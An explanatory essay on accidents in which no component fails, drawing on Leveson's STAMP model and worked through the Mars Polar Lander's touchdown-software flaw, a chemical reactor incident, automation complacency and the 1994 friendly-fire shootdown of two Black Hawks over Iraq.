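# Accidents in which no part fails: unsafe interactions, and operators who watch less when a machine is watching

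## What it means for an accident to happen without a failure

A component interaction accident comes from the way the parts of a system act on one another, and it can happen even when every part does exactly what its designers asked of it. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson distinguished these accidents from component failure accidents, in which something breaks or someone does not do their job, and argued that interaction accidents grow more common as designs grow more complex. Her examples come mostly from spacecraft, chemical plants, aircraft and ships. Writers on AI safety have since taken up the idea. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Dan Hendrycks argues that accident models built around the breakdown of single parts do not suit systems in which people and technology work together, and he counts AI among the technologies that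 need a different approach.

A component here is any device, program, person or organisation that has a job to do in a system. Whether a component failed in an accident depends on what counts as a failure, and engineers use the word more narrowly than most people do.

### Failure, reliability, safety and hazard

In engineering, a component fails when it does not meet its specified requirements. Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes slowed the car as well as they were designed to, so nobody would say they failed, even though the driver needed more than that to avoid the crash. If nobody has specified or assumed any requirements for a component, nothing it does can count as a failure.

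A requirement can itself be dangerous, and a component that meets it has not failed. In such cases, Leveson places the problem in the design of the whole system. An inspector who checks each part of the finished machine against its own specification will find nothing wrong. A critic could say that the designers are components too, since they have a job to do, and that they failed at it. That is a fair use of the words, but the inspector would still find no faulty part in the machine.

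Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Engineers often express it as a mean time between failures. Safety is the absence of accidents, and an accident is an unplanned loss that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The loss may be a death, an injury, polluted land, or a space mission that returns no data.

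A system can reliably do what it was built to do and still be unsafe. Leveson's example is a chemical plant that turns out its product year after year while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood. Human operators can also be unreliable and prevent an accident. An operator who departs from the written procedure is unreliable by definition, since the procedure is the requirement, but sometimes the procedure is wrong for the circumstances and breaking it averts an accident. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators made matters worse by following their training. Leveson remarks that organisations praise people for breaking the rules when it turns out well and punish them for unreliability when it does not.

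Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank is more reliable because it ruptures less often, but when it does rupture, the pressure inside is higher and the damage is greater.

On this view, the aim is to prevent hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. In a chemical plant, a hazard might be a release of toxic gas. Whether anyone dies then depends on the wind and on who lives nearby, which the plant's designers do not control. Leveson deliberately keeps the definition narrow. Any aeroplane in the air could crash, but calling flying a hazard would not help a designer, so for air traffic control the hazard is two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation.

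This definition does not depend on whether a part fails. Parts can fail without creating a hazard. For example, if the cable of an old railway signal snapped, a weight dropped the arm to the stop position. A system can also enter a hazardous state while all its parts are working properly.

### Two types of accident

In a component failure accident, one or more parts break, perhaps in sequence. Engineers usually treat such failures as random events that occur at some rate. A component interaction accident needs no such random event, because the design contains an unsafe combination that causes harm whenever certain circumstances arise. Leveson's standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999 when its software mistook a stray signal from the landing legs for a touchdown. Her less famous example of a chemical reactor in England shows how hard it is to be sure that nothing failed.

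A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into a reflux condenser, which removed the heat of the reaction. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, when catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the flow of cooling water stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened as it should, and the contents went into the atmosphere. Leveson concluded in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that the accident involved no component failures. The software and hardware had worked as specified, and together they had produced a hazardous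 state.

An earlier account is more complicated. Trevor Kletz (1981), in *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, a safety newsletter from the chemical company ICI, reported that when the alarm sounded, the operators went to find out why the oil was low. By the time they established that the level was normal and the signal false, the reactor had overheated.

The false signal was itself a failure, since no sensible specification would have a sensor report low oil when there is plenty. But it explains only why the accident happened on that particular day. A true signal at the same moment would have held the same valve, with the same result. The danger lay in a blanket instruction that took no account of what the reactor was doing when the fault appeared. Kletz put the accident down to "faults of analysis", as distinct from faults in equipment or program. The team that carried out a hazard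 study of the plant had treated the computer as a black box and did not ask what it would do in each possible circumstance.

The difference determines which remedies work. Engineers guard against component failure with better parts and with redundancy, meaning spares that take over when a part breaks. If a pump fails on one day in a thousand and its spare is equally reliable, both fail on the same day about once in a million days, but only if the failures are independent. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an example of failures that were not independent, in which an airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because the mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three newly installed oil plugs.

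Backup parts don't prevent an unsafe interaction, because there is no random failure for them to guard against. Two computers with the same instruction will hold the same valve at the same moment every time, and a more reliable computer will do so more reliably. A second oil sensor might have helped that day if the computer had acted only when both sensors agreed, but it would not have helped on a day when the oil really was low.

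Changing how the parts interact helps. Leveson suggests a physical interlock that keeps the catalyst valve shut while the water valve is closed. Some water was already flowing when the controls froze, so the interlock would have had to keep the catalyst valve shut unless enough water was flowing.

Redundancy can also create unsafe interactions. Leveson cites the flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its computer control system. Every software problem in those tests came from the extra program that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. Hendrycks writes that people who receive contradictory instructions from redundant monitoring systems may not know which to believe.

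### How Perrow's system accident differs

Charles Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes a related kind of accident, the system accident, in which two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, interact in a way that nobody foresaw and defeat the safeguards. Perrow, a sociologist, first set out the theory in full in 1984. He expects these accidents in systems that are both complex, meaning their parts can affect one another along unplanned paths, and tightly coupled, meaning trouble spreads quickly and there is little slack in which to stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can always stand in for an absent teacher.

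In Perrow's model case, Three Mile Island, four things failed. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any one of these failures easily, but the four together produced misleading indications, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

Leveson adopted Perrow's term in 2004 but used it more broadly, applying it to accidents in which she counted no failures, such as the loss of the Mars lander. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Perrow concentrated on accidents that result from failures, whereas components that work properly can also interact unsafely.

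Part of this disagreement is about counting. Perrow lists design among the things that can be faulty, next to equipment, procedures and operators. Counted his way, the reactor accident had two failures, a false signal and a bad instruction, and it makes a perfectly good system accident. Counted Leveson's way it had one at most. Still, the choice of definition affects where people look. An analyst who goes down a list of parts and asks how each could break has no reason to stop at a part that works, and the computer in the reactor plant worked. (Perrow also holds that in some systems such accidents are inevitable, which Leveson disputes.)

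### The control loop

Leveson uses an idea from control engineering to explain how working parts produce an accident. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, influences a process through control actions and learns about it through feedback. To choose its actions, the controller needs a process model, which is a picture of the process's current state and how that state can change.

A thermostat has about the simplest process model there is. The model consists of the current temperature, the target temperature and perhaps a rule or two about how heating works. The thermostat switches the heater on when the current temperature in its model is below the target. It updates that figure as a sensor reports the rising temperature, and switches the heater off when the figure reaches the target. A human controller's process model is a set of beliefs that serves the same function.

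If someone puts a hot lamp next to the sensor, the room grows cold, even though the sensor measures correctly, the thermostat follows its rule and the heater would work if switched on. The thermostat's process model no longer matches the room. Leveson holds that this kind of mismatch can usually explain component interaction accidents. A controller with a wrong model may give an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, give the right command too early or too late, or continue it for the wrong length of time.

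In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart marked it with the letter R, so one of them typed R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R stood for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson gives seven possible explanations for the typed letter, ranging from a pilot who did not verify the new course to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Some involve failures in the strict sense, since the captain skipped the usual check by the other pilot. Others involve a mismatch between the chart and the database, each of which made sense alone.

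The *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry accident was a similar mixture. The captain left Zeebrugge believing that the bow doors were shut. He could not see them from the wheelhouse, and no light there showed their position. The ship capsized and 193 people died. The crew member responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin, which is a failure on any definition. But the captain's process model was wrong because the ship's design gave him no feedback, and this would have been true whatever the reason the doors were open. Leveson bases a general account of accidents, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), on control loops like these.

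### The operator who believes that the machine has it covered

A process model can include beliefs about who is doing what. Leveson describes the loss of a Milstar military satellite, which resulted from a typing error in a data file for the launcher's computer. A test with the real file could have exposed the error. Nobody was running that test, though each developer thought somebody else was.

Hendrycks describes the same problem with a machine in place of the colleague. He suggests that a usually careful operator may become less careful once a technology seems to be handling part of the job. He offers this as an illustration, without data. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation.

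The example is an interaction because the person's behaviour depends on what else is in the system. The operator is diligent when tested alone, and the machine performs to specification when tested alone, but neither test shows how the operator behaves alongside the machine. Leveson similarly says that one can measure the reliability of a single valve, but that calling it safe is meaningless without knowing the plant around it.

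Testing an inspector and a machine separately can greatly underestimate how many defects they will miss together. Suppose, for illustration, that each misses 5 per cent of defects when working alone. If they miss defects independently, both will miss 0.25 per cent, and a manager might well put that figure in a safety report. But suppose that the inspector relaxes when the machine is running and misses 60 per cent of the defects it lets through. The pair then misses 3 per cent, which is twelve times the reported figure but still less than either misses alone. With a weaker machine that misses 10 per cent, the pair would miss 6 per cent, more than the inspector would miss without a machine.

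Whether the inspector has failed is less clear than the heading of Hendrycks's passage, "Accidents Without Failure", suggests. If the job description requires a full check of every item, an inspector who checks less has failed by Leveson's definition, because the requirement was not met. If it only requires the inspector to supervise the machine, there may be no requirement definite enough to break. A rule that requires hours of unbroken attention to a machine that is nearly always right may also be more than a person can follow, much as the late driver demanded too much of the brakes. The example is therefore better evidence that separate tests mislead than that nobody failed.

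Automation complacency means watching an automated system less than its risks call for, and so missing its errors. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or taking the absence of a warning to mean that all is well, despite available evidence to the contrary. For example, an operator who never checks the oil gauge because an alarm is fitted shows complacency, while one who sees a normal reading on the gauge when the alarm sounds but still believes the alarm shows bias.

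## The Mars Polar Lander, 1999

The Mars Polar Lander was a NASA spacecraft meant to land near the south pole of Mars and study the climate for 90 days. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed the mission, and the aerospace company Lockheed Martin built the craft. It reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Shortly before entering the atmosphere, it turned as planned, which pointed its antenna away from the Earth, and the signal stopped. It should have landed 12 minutes later and begun to transmit 24 minutes after that, but no signal ever came.

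Nobody knows for certain why the lander was lost. It sent no data during its descent, because the project had decided to spend money only on what directly helped it to land, so investigators had to rely on ground tests and the lander's software. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board considered 33 ways the mission could have failed and judged seven of them plausible, including a micrometeoroid hole in the heat shield and a landing site too steep to survive. The board judged an early shutdown of the engines the most probable cause and had "little doubt" about it.

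According to a second group of investigators, in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), there is no way to tell whether the lander reached the last stage of the descent, when it would have flown on its engines. If it did, the engines almost certainly stopped too early. The step-by-step account of the crash is therefore an inference, though a strong one.

### The false signal and the fall

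The lander's three legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, while the craft still hung from its parachute. Each leg carried a magnetic sensor that switched on when the foot moved relative to the leg, as it would on touching the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust might tip the lander over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop all the engines.

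The jolt of unfolding could also switch a sensor on for a moment. In ground tests these false signals lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two "on" readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal would always cover two readings if it lasted 20 milliseconds or more, and never if it lasted less than 10. Between those limits it depended on the timing of the readings, so a 12-millisecond signal would cover two about one time in five.

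After the loss, engineers tested a similar lander that NASA was preparing for 2001, unfolding its legs twice in a cold vacuum chamber. The false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in one test and 16, 12 and 25 in the other, so each test produced at least one that was certain to count as a touchdown. Spaceflight Now reported that the sensors tripped in four of five tests on the 2001 craft.

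The software was not supposed to stop the engines until the radar showed a height of 40 metres. The lander reached that height about a minute after the legs had opened. The sensors had long since stopped signalling touchdown, but the software had stored their earlier signal and acted on it as soon as the shutdown was enabled. The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second. Without thrust, it would have hit the ground a little over two seconds later at about 22 metres per second (50 miles an hour), instead of the planned 2.4 metres per second.

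### The missing line

In simplified form, the program for each leg worked as follows. At the start, `touched_down` and `enabled` are false and `sensor_good` is true.

```
every 10 milliseconds:
    previous = current
    current  = sensor reading
    if previous and current are both on:
        touched_down = true
    if touched_down and sensor_good and enabled:
        stop the engines

once, when the radar shows 40 metres:
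    if previous and current are both on:
        sensor_good = false
    enabled = true
```

At 40 metres, the program checks for broken sensors. If a sensor reads "on" while the lander is still in the air, the program marks it as bad and ignores it from then on. A sensor that had switched on only briefly, a minute earlier, would pass this check.

Nothing in the program ever set `touched_down` back to false. The engineers on the 2001 lander corrected this with a single line, which they put just before the comparison of the two readings:

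```
    touched_down = false
```

With that line, a touchdown counts only while the two latest readings support it. The trace below follows one leg whose false signal lasts for two readings.

| Moment | Sensor | `touched_down` as built | `touched_down` with the added line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs unfold at about 1,500 m, first reading | on | false | false |
| 10 milliseconds later | on | true | true |
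| 10 milliseconds later | off | true | false |
| About a minute later, at 40 m | off | true, so the engines stop | false, so the engines keep running |
| Touchdown, after two readings | on | (already crashed) | true, so the engines stop |

The added line costs nothing at a real landing, since the two readings take at most 20 of the 50 milliseconds allowed.

In Leveson's terms, the software was a controller with a wrong process model. It had stored a value indicating that the lander was on the ground, and no later reading could change that value. A thermostat with the same flaw would store the first temperature reading above its target and never switch the heater on again.

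A sensor that had actually failed and stuck in the "on" position would have caused no trouble. When the engineers tested that case, the program marked the sensor as bad, ignored it, and stopped the engines when another leg touched down. According to JPL's board, this result gave them some confidence in the software. They had not tested a sensor that switched on and then off.

### How the requirement lost its content

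Engineers derived the touchdown software's requirements specification, which was written for the programmers, from the system-level requirements for the whole lander. The system-level requirements prohibited using the touchdown data until the lander had descended to 12 metres above the surface, a height the project later changed to 40 metres. The software specification did not include this rule.

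The same system-level document also required the program to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, which is why it was already reading them when the legs opened. The early start was meant to keep the processor's load constant, because sudden changes in load had caused problems on earlier missions. It was a sensible safety measure, though the board thought in hindsight that it would have been better not to read the sensors until the lander was down to 40 metres.

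The height rule had already lost something before it disappeared. Its purpose was to protect the lander against failed sensors and false signals, but the document did not mention either. Then the authors of the software specification carried over the rest of the touchdown requirements and left this rule out. Four instructions remained:

- read each sensor 100 times a second;
- be able to do so whether or not the shutdown is enabled;
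- on enabling it, mark as bad any sensor that reads "on" twice in a row;
- declare a landing after two such readings from any good sensor.

A programmer who had only these would have no reason to throw away a touchdown recorded at 1,500 metres.

The full rule might not have saved the lander. The program as built only stored the result of the early readings, and a programmer might have thought that storing a value is not using it. Someone who knew the rule's purpose would almost certainly not have made that mistake. The board suspected that even a systems engineer who heard about the false signals might have assumed that the height rule dealt with them.

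In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson argues that engineers should record the reason for each requirement, because a reviewer who knows the reason may notice when the requirement is missing. She also complains that standards and industry practice often forbid requirements about what software must not do, although most safety requirements are easiest to express that way. The lost rule was of this kind, and the four instructions that survived all concern what the software must do.

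A test of the lander's legs on 16 June 1997 recorded the false signals, but nobody considered them when the project reviewed the touchdown code on 30 June. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about them, did not attend the review. JPL's board linked such lapses to the project's staffing. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, a few worked 80, and many key technical areas had only one person. NASA's independent team estimated that the lander and its companion orbiter were underfunded by at least 30 per cent.

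### Why the tests and the fault tree missed it

Unit tests checked each software unit against its written requirements. The height rule was not among those requirements, so no unit test covered it. The rule was also missing from the requirements for the system tests.

One system test could have exposed the fault by luck. On 4 June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs of the actual lander with the touchdown software running, but the sensors had been wired to match an incorrect drawing and could not send their signals to the computer. Technicians found the mistake when they pushed up on the feet to imitate a landing and nothing registered. They rewired the sensors and repeated the push successfully, but nobody unfolded the legs again. The second push showed that the computer would detect a real touchdown, but could not show how it would respond to a false touchdown signal.

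A mistake during a test run on the 2001 lander eventually revealed the fault. An engineer pressed too early on the button that simulated a touchdown, noticed the mistake and let go. This reproduced the false signal, and later in the run the engines shut down before the landing.

JPL had already considered this event. It had lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, the lander's companion, in September 1999, and in response it gathered more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that might go wrong with the landing. They drew up a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a loss and works backwards through the events that could produce it. The tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. The experts asked what protection the lander had against each event, and after Lockheed Martin described the software and its testing, they had no concerns about the premature signal. They issued their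 final report on 1 December, two days before the landing.

The description could have reassured them. An honest account of the intended design would have included three protections: the shutdown was disabled above 40 metres, one stray reading could not trigger it, and the program rejected faulty sensors. Each existed in some form. A reader could see the danger only by following the stored value through the program from the moment the legs open.

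Leveson objects to the board's advice that future projects should use more fault trees and similar methods. She argues that engineers developed these methods for hardware that wears out at random, and that they do little against design errors, the only kind software contains. The accident supports her argument only in part, because the fault tree did identify the right event. The experts went wrong when they relied on a description of the program instead of examining the program itself.

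Another error in the same software suggests that a fault tree can work if it leads people to examine the code. The lander was supposed to switch to a backup radio receiver if it heard nothing from Earth for a set time. But after landing, the timer could not start until a command had arrived, so if the main receiver had broken during the descent, the lander would not have switched. A separate sequence of commands, due to start some days later, would have made the switch in most cases. The reviews and tests before launch had missed this error too. Investigators found it after the loss, when a fault tree led them to the code.

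### Whether anything failed

In Leveson's view, neither the legs nor the software failed, because both performed as their requirements specified. She writes that the noise from the legs was normal and expected, and that the software engineers had been told such a signal would indicate a landing.

JPL's board described the same software differently, saying that it was meant to ignore early signals but "was not properly implemented" and did not behave as intended. NASA's team noted that the software had no requirement to clear false signals, yet named inadequate software design and inadequate testing as the underlying cause. Leveson herself writes in her paper on spacecraft that the software should have ignored the signal.

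These statements are compatible because they refer to different requirements. The program followed all four instructions in the software specification. It read the sensors at the right rate while the engine shutdown was disabled, checked for faulty sensors when the shutdown was enabled, and declared a landing after two consecutive touchdown readings from a sensor that had passed the check. But on the natural reading of the system-level document, the program broke the height rule, because it stopped the engines using data from 1,500 metres. It plainly did not do what the people who wrote that rule intended.

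The sensors support Leveson's argument better, although the board did find weaknesses in them. Their circuit had no electrical filter and no particular protection against electromagnetic interference, so a very fast stray pulse might have reached the computer. The board still concluded that the design should have worked as expected electrically. Its criticism concerned interference, while the signal that probably destroyed the lander came from the movement of the legs. A filter would have been an awkward remedy, because to suppress a 33-millisecond signal it would have had to delay a real one by about as long. With up to 20 milliseconds more for the two readings, the total delay could have exceeded the 50 milliseconds allowed.

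The objection that designers are components too, and can fail, is correct about the project. Someone left a rule out of the specification, someone made an error in the wiring drawing, and nobody repeated the leg test.

The distinction is still useful, because backup parts would have helped no more here than at the chemical reactor. The lander already had three sensors, one on each leg, so that it could detect touchdown even if one leg missed it. But this redundancy made a false shutdown more likely, because any one of the three could stop the engines. If each leg had an even chance of producing a false signal long enough to count, the chance of at least one such signal would be seven in eight. The designers could have required two legs to agree, but in one of the two vacuum tests, two legs gave signals that would have counted. At a real landing, waiting for a second leg might also have tipped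 the craft over.

Still, whether anything failed depends on which requirements count. If all of them do, including "land safely", then every accident involves a failure and Leveson's category is empty. If only the part's own specification counts, engineers could make a faulty program correct by deleting a sentence from that specification, which is roughly what happened here.

A sensible middle course is to judge a part by the requirements that its builders worked from and its testers checked. By that standard, the lander's software did not fail. The standard is useful because it identifies accidents that testing parts against their own specifications will not prevent. Someone has to compare the specifications with each other and with the behaviour of the real hardware, and STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, tries to make that kind of work systematic. On the lander, that would have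 meant comparing the leg test of 16 June 1997 with the code that the reviewers read two weeks later.

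## The shootdown of two American helicopters over Iraq, 1994

The longest worked example in *Engineering a Safer World* is an accident involving people and organisations. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Fifteen were American, and the others included British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish citizens. The sky was clear, the pilots were experienced, and the crew of a radar aircraft were controlling the traffic.

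Some of the people involved broke the rules, so this accident did involve failures. But many others followed their orders or usual practice, and their actions still led the fighter pilots to believe that no friendly helicopter could be there.

Leveson worked from the official accident report, a review by the GAO (the audit office of the US Congress) and two books. One book is by Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied the shootdown for his doctorate, and the other is by Joan Piper, the mother of one of the victims. The evidence is limited because the rules for opening fire remain secret and several witnesses testified while facing possible prosecution.

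### The flight and the attack

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and its allies enforced a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft in northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. Army helicopters flew into the zone almost daily from Diyarbakir in Turkey. On 14 April the crews of two of them radioed the radar aircraft as they crossed the border, then landed at Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq. Half an hour later they took off for Irbil, a town deep in the zone, and reported that too.

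The helicopters then entered a valley, and the mountains cut off their signals. The computer kept moving the helicopters' symbol across the controllers' screens at its last known speed and direction. A surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior controller's screen to mark where the helicopters had last appeared. The senior controller did not respond, and after 60 seconds the arrow vanished.

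The F-15s entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters. Their job was to search it for hostile aircraft before any allied aircraft went in. A minute after they reported their arrival, a controller removed the helicopters' symbol from the screens. A minute after that, the lead pilot's radar picked up a low, slow-moving contact.

The lead pilot queried the contact electronically. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer such a query with a code, a system known as IFF (identification friend or foe). The first type of query brought no friendly reply. The second brought one for about a second, then nothing for another four or five. The pilot also reported the contact to the radar aircraft, where the controller answered "clean there", meaning that the controller saw nothing at that spot. After a second report three minutes later, the controller answered "hits there", meaning that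 something was showing on the radar. For an aircraft known to be friendly, the controller would have said "paint there".

The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, misidentified them as Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used, and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two," and later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot told the radar aircraft's crew that he was engaging, and the two pilots destroyed one helicopter each, seven minutes after the first radar contact.

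### The STAMP model

Leveson analyses the shootdown with STAMP, her account of accidents as inadequate control. Its three main concepts are the safety constraint, the hierarchical control structure and the process model, which the thermostat illustrated.

A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that the system must enforce to avoid a hazard. Designers begin with a constraint on the whole system and derive narrower ones for its parts. In the chemical reactor, the temperature had to stay below a certain level. The designers chose to cool it with a condenser, so water had to be flowing whenever catalyst went in. They then put a computer in control of the valves, so the program had to keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve was open.

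A control structure is a hierarchy of controllers, each of which enforces the constraints assigned to it and limits what the level below may do. In a regulated industry, it might run from the legislature through a regulator and a company's managers to the operators and the machine. Commands and rules go down, and reports and measurements come back up. A manager needs a process model as much as a thermostat does, though the manager's model includes things like the state of the staff's training.

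An accident then means that the structure did not enforce a constraint. Either a controller's commands were unsafe, missing or badly timed, or the level below did not carry out good commands. When several controllers share a process, each may also assume that another is handling it, as the Milstar developers did. Component failures still matter, but an analyst who finds one also asks why nothing prevented it or contained its effects.

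STAMP also treats a system as constantly changing. A structure that enforced its constraints when it was new may stop doing so as people, equipment and tasks change, so somebody has to keep checking it.

### The control structure over northern Iraq

At the top, the President and the Secretary of Defense acted through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who set guidelines for the rules of engagement, which specified what a pilot had to do before firing. The rules in force were deliberately cautious because aircraft of several countries shared the sky, and they were meant to slow down any confrontation. The US commander in Europe set up a task force to run the operation and had to keep its plans up to date with the mission.

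The task force commander was based at Incirlik in Turkey. Below him, an air headquarters on the same base ran the fighters and radar aircraft, while an Army coordination centre ran the helicopters from Zakhu and Diyarbakir. On paper, the air headquarters also had tactical control of the helicopters once they were in the zone.

Command over the fighters went from the air headquarters to a mission director on the ground, then to an airborne commander in the radar aircraft, and then to the pilots. The rules required pilots to report to the airborne commander when they intercepted an unidentified aircraft. The radar aircraft also carried a senior controller, who supervised an en route controller for traffic outside the zone and a zone controller for traffic inside it. A separate surveillance section dealt with unknown aircraft.

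The table sets out what each controller had to ensure and how its process model differed from the facts.

| Controller | Constraint to enforce | Process model | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force commander | Plans must prevent friendly fire, and someone must check that they work | All squadrons get the helicopters' flight times, and the radar crew follow the flights | The F-15 squadron did not get the times, and the radar crew had lost track of the flight |
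| Air and Army headquarters | Fighter pilots must know which friendly aircraft are in the zone | Both services have the same orders and the information they need | The orders differed, and the helicopters' plans had not reached the F-15 pilots |
| Airborne commander | Fighter pilots must follow the rules of engagement | The helicopters have landed near the border, and the pilots will ask before firing | The helicopters were deep in the zone, and the pilots did not ask |
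| Radar crew | Track every aircraft in the zone and warn fighters about friendly ones | Helicopters stay near the border and need little attention | The helicopters were on their way to Irbil |
| Helicopter pilots | Remain identifiable and within reach by radio | Their code and frequency are correct, and the radar crew are tracking them | Both were wrong for the zone, and nobody was tracking them |
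| Fighter pilots | Never treat a friendly aircraft as a threat | No friendly aircraft has entered yet | Two had entered an hour earlier |

### Why each action looked right

Leveson's simplest explanation for the F-15 pilots' mistake is that "they believed what they were told", though writers have also offered elaborate psychological ones. Nearly everyone had told the pilots they would be first into the zone. A standing order barred allied aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it. The timetable strapped to each pilot's knee listed the F-15s first among the day's flights and left out the helicopters. The morning briefing did not mention the helicopters either. The mission director, and later the airborne commander, told the lead pilot that there was nothing new. By then the helicopters had called the radar aircraft three times, but its crew did not pass this on.

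Looking at the helicopters did little to correct that belief. The lead pilot passed at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side and 300 feet above, and by his own account got three glances of less than 1.25 seconds each. The helicopters carried external fuel tanks, which made them resemble Hinds. The training photographs, supplied by the Army, were all taken from the ground, and none showed a Black Hawk with the tanks. Other F-15 pilots who repeated the pass for investigators could not identify the helicopters or see any of the six American flags on each. If a Black Hawk and a Hind look alike at a given distance and speed, a glance gives the pilot no reason to change his mind about which one he is seeing.

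The helicopter pilots were using the wrong identification code because their orders had never given them the right one. Aircraft were supposed to send code 42 outside the zone and 52 inside it. About two years earlier, someone on the air headquarters staff had introduced the second code and announced it in the daily flight order. The Army received its copy electronically, and that version left out the change. Radar crews had noticed for months that the helicopters sent the wrong code but did not correct it.

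The helicopter pilots also stayed on the en route radio frequency, as instructed, so they could not hear the fighters talking about them. The F-15s used radios that hopped between frequencies to defeat jamming, and these could not work with the helicopters' radios. One helicopter had an older version of the equipment, and the other had the right version but lacked the codes needed to synchronise it. The air headquarters had refused to supply the codes because some Army helicopters could not have used them. The task force commander testified that he had been told that keeping the helicopters on the en route frequency was a safety measure. The fighters could have switched to an ordinary radio mode, but the Black Hawk was not on the list of aircraft types for which their orders required it.

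The services also planned their flights differently. The Air Force worked to a fixed timetable, while Army crews often learned their destinations only on reaching Zakhu, so the daily order gave the helicopters' times as "as required". But this flight was arranged in advance, and still nobody told the F-15 pilots about it. The Army had asked for permission two days ahead because the helicopters were carrying senior officers, and the commanding general approved the flight the day before. By that evening the task force's operations centre had the destinations, but it had no procedure for passing them to the air headquarters.

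Aboard the radar aircraft, no controller was clearly responsible for helicopters. The en route controller was supposed to hand aircraft over to the zone controller at the border. Crews skipped this handover for helicopters, which usually flew only the few miles to Zakhu, because two handovers in a short time seemed a waste of effort. The zone controller therefore never spoke to the Black Hawks. When the helicopters left Zakhu, their pilots told the en route controller they were going from "Whiskey" to "Lima" and assumed he would follow their route by these code names. He did not know which towns the names meant. After the shootdown he looked for the card that listed them and found it in the surveillance section.

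The surveillance officer testified that her section covered only the area south of the 36th parallel, the zone's southern edge. The other controllers thought it handled unknown aircraft everywhere, which was correct under Air Force regulations. Another crew member said that when they arrived in Turkey, an instructor told them to ignore the helicopters. The crew were on their first day together. They had done only one of the two required simulator sessions, and its list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks.

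The airborne commander heard the lead pilot's reports of a radar contact. He expected the pilots to inspect the aircraft and then ask him what to do. He testified that when he heard "engaged", he thought they were going down to look. He had a radar screen in front of him but had never learned what its symbols meant.

The task force commander had reasons to think all was well. He often flew as a passenger on the helicopters, where he heard the pilots report their positions by code name and saw no sign that the radar crew were ignoring them. He also flew with an F-16 squadron, whose briefings included the helicopters' times. The squadron's staff collected this information themselves because F-16s often flew low and had to avoid the helicopters. The F-15 squadron across the street did not collect it, so the commander was wrong to generalise from the F-16 briefings.

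### Drift

The operation had run for over three years without an accident of this kind, but its safeguards had weakened. In 1991 the task force withdrew many of its ground troops, and the officer who had kept the Army and the air headquarters in touch left. Nobody took over the work, and the operations plan still described the old arrangement in 1994. Because the helicopters often went to Zakhu, the task force let them enter the zone before the fighters had searched it, but did not tell the fighter pilots. The last staff officer who actively coordinated helicopter flights with the air headquarters left in January 1994.

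These changes had practical reasons, or at least did no visible harm at the time. Each removed a way a fighter pilot might have learned that a helicopter was there. The remaining safeguards were enough while helicopters mostly stayed near the border and fighters flew high above them. Leveson calls it asynchronous evolution when one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not change to match.

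In her 2004 paper, Leveson quotes the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that many people's ordinary efforts to work more productively and cheaply create the conditions for an accident. After that, "a quite normal variation in somebody's behavior can then release an accident." Her own example is the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, which had a catastrophic gas leak in 1984. The owners had turned off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff, and none of these decisions alone had made the plant dangerous.

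In October 1993 the helicopter pilots complained that fighters kept locking radar onto them, and said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters. They did not get new radios until after the shootdown.

Snook gave the best-known account of this process in *Friendly Fire* (2000), calling it practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. An operation's designers write rules for the worst case, in which every unit's actions immediately affect the others. On most days the units hardly affect one another, and the rules seem excessive. Each unit adapts them to its own work, and nothing bad happens. Then a situation suddenly makes the units depend on one another. Each works by its own adapted practice while assuming that the others still follow the written rules.

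The missing handover fits this description well. The radar crews had dropped it because it was inefficient, and the fighter pilots had no reason to suspect this. Snook also explains that such a gap can last for years because nobody has a reason to look for it while nothing goes wrong.

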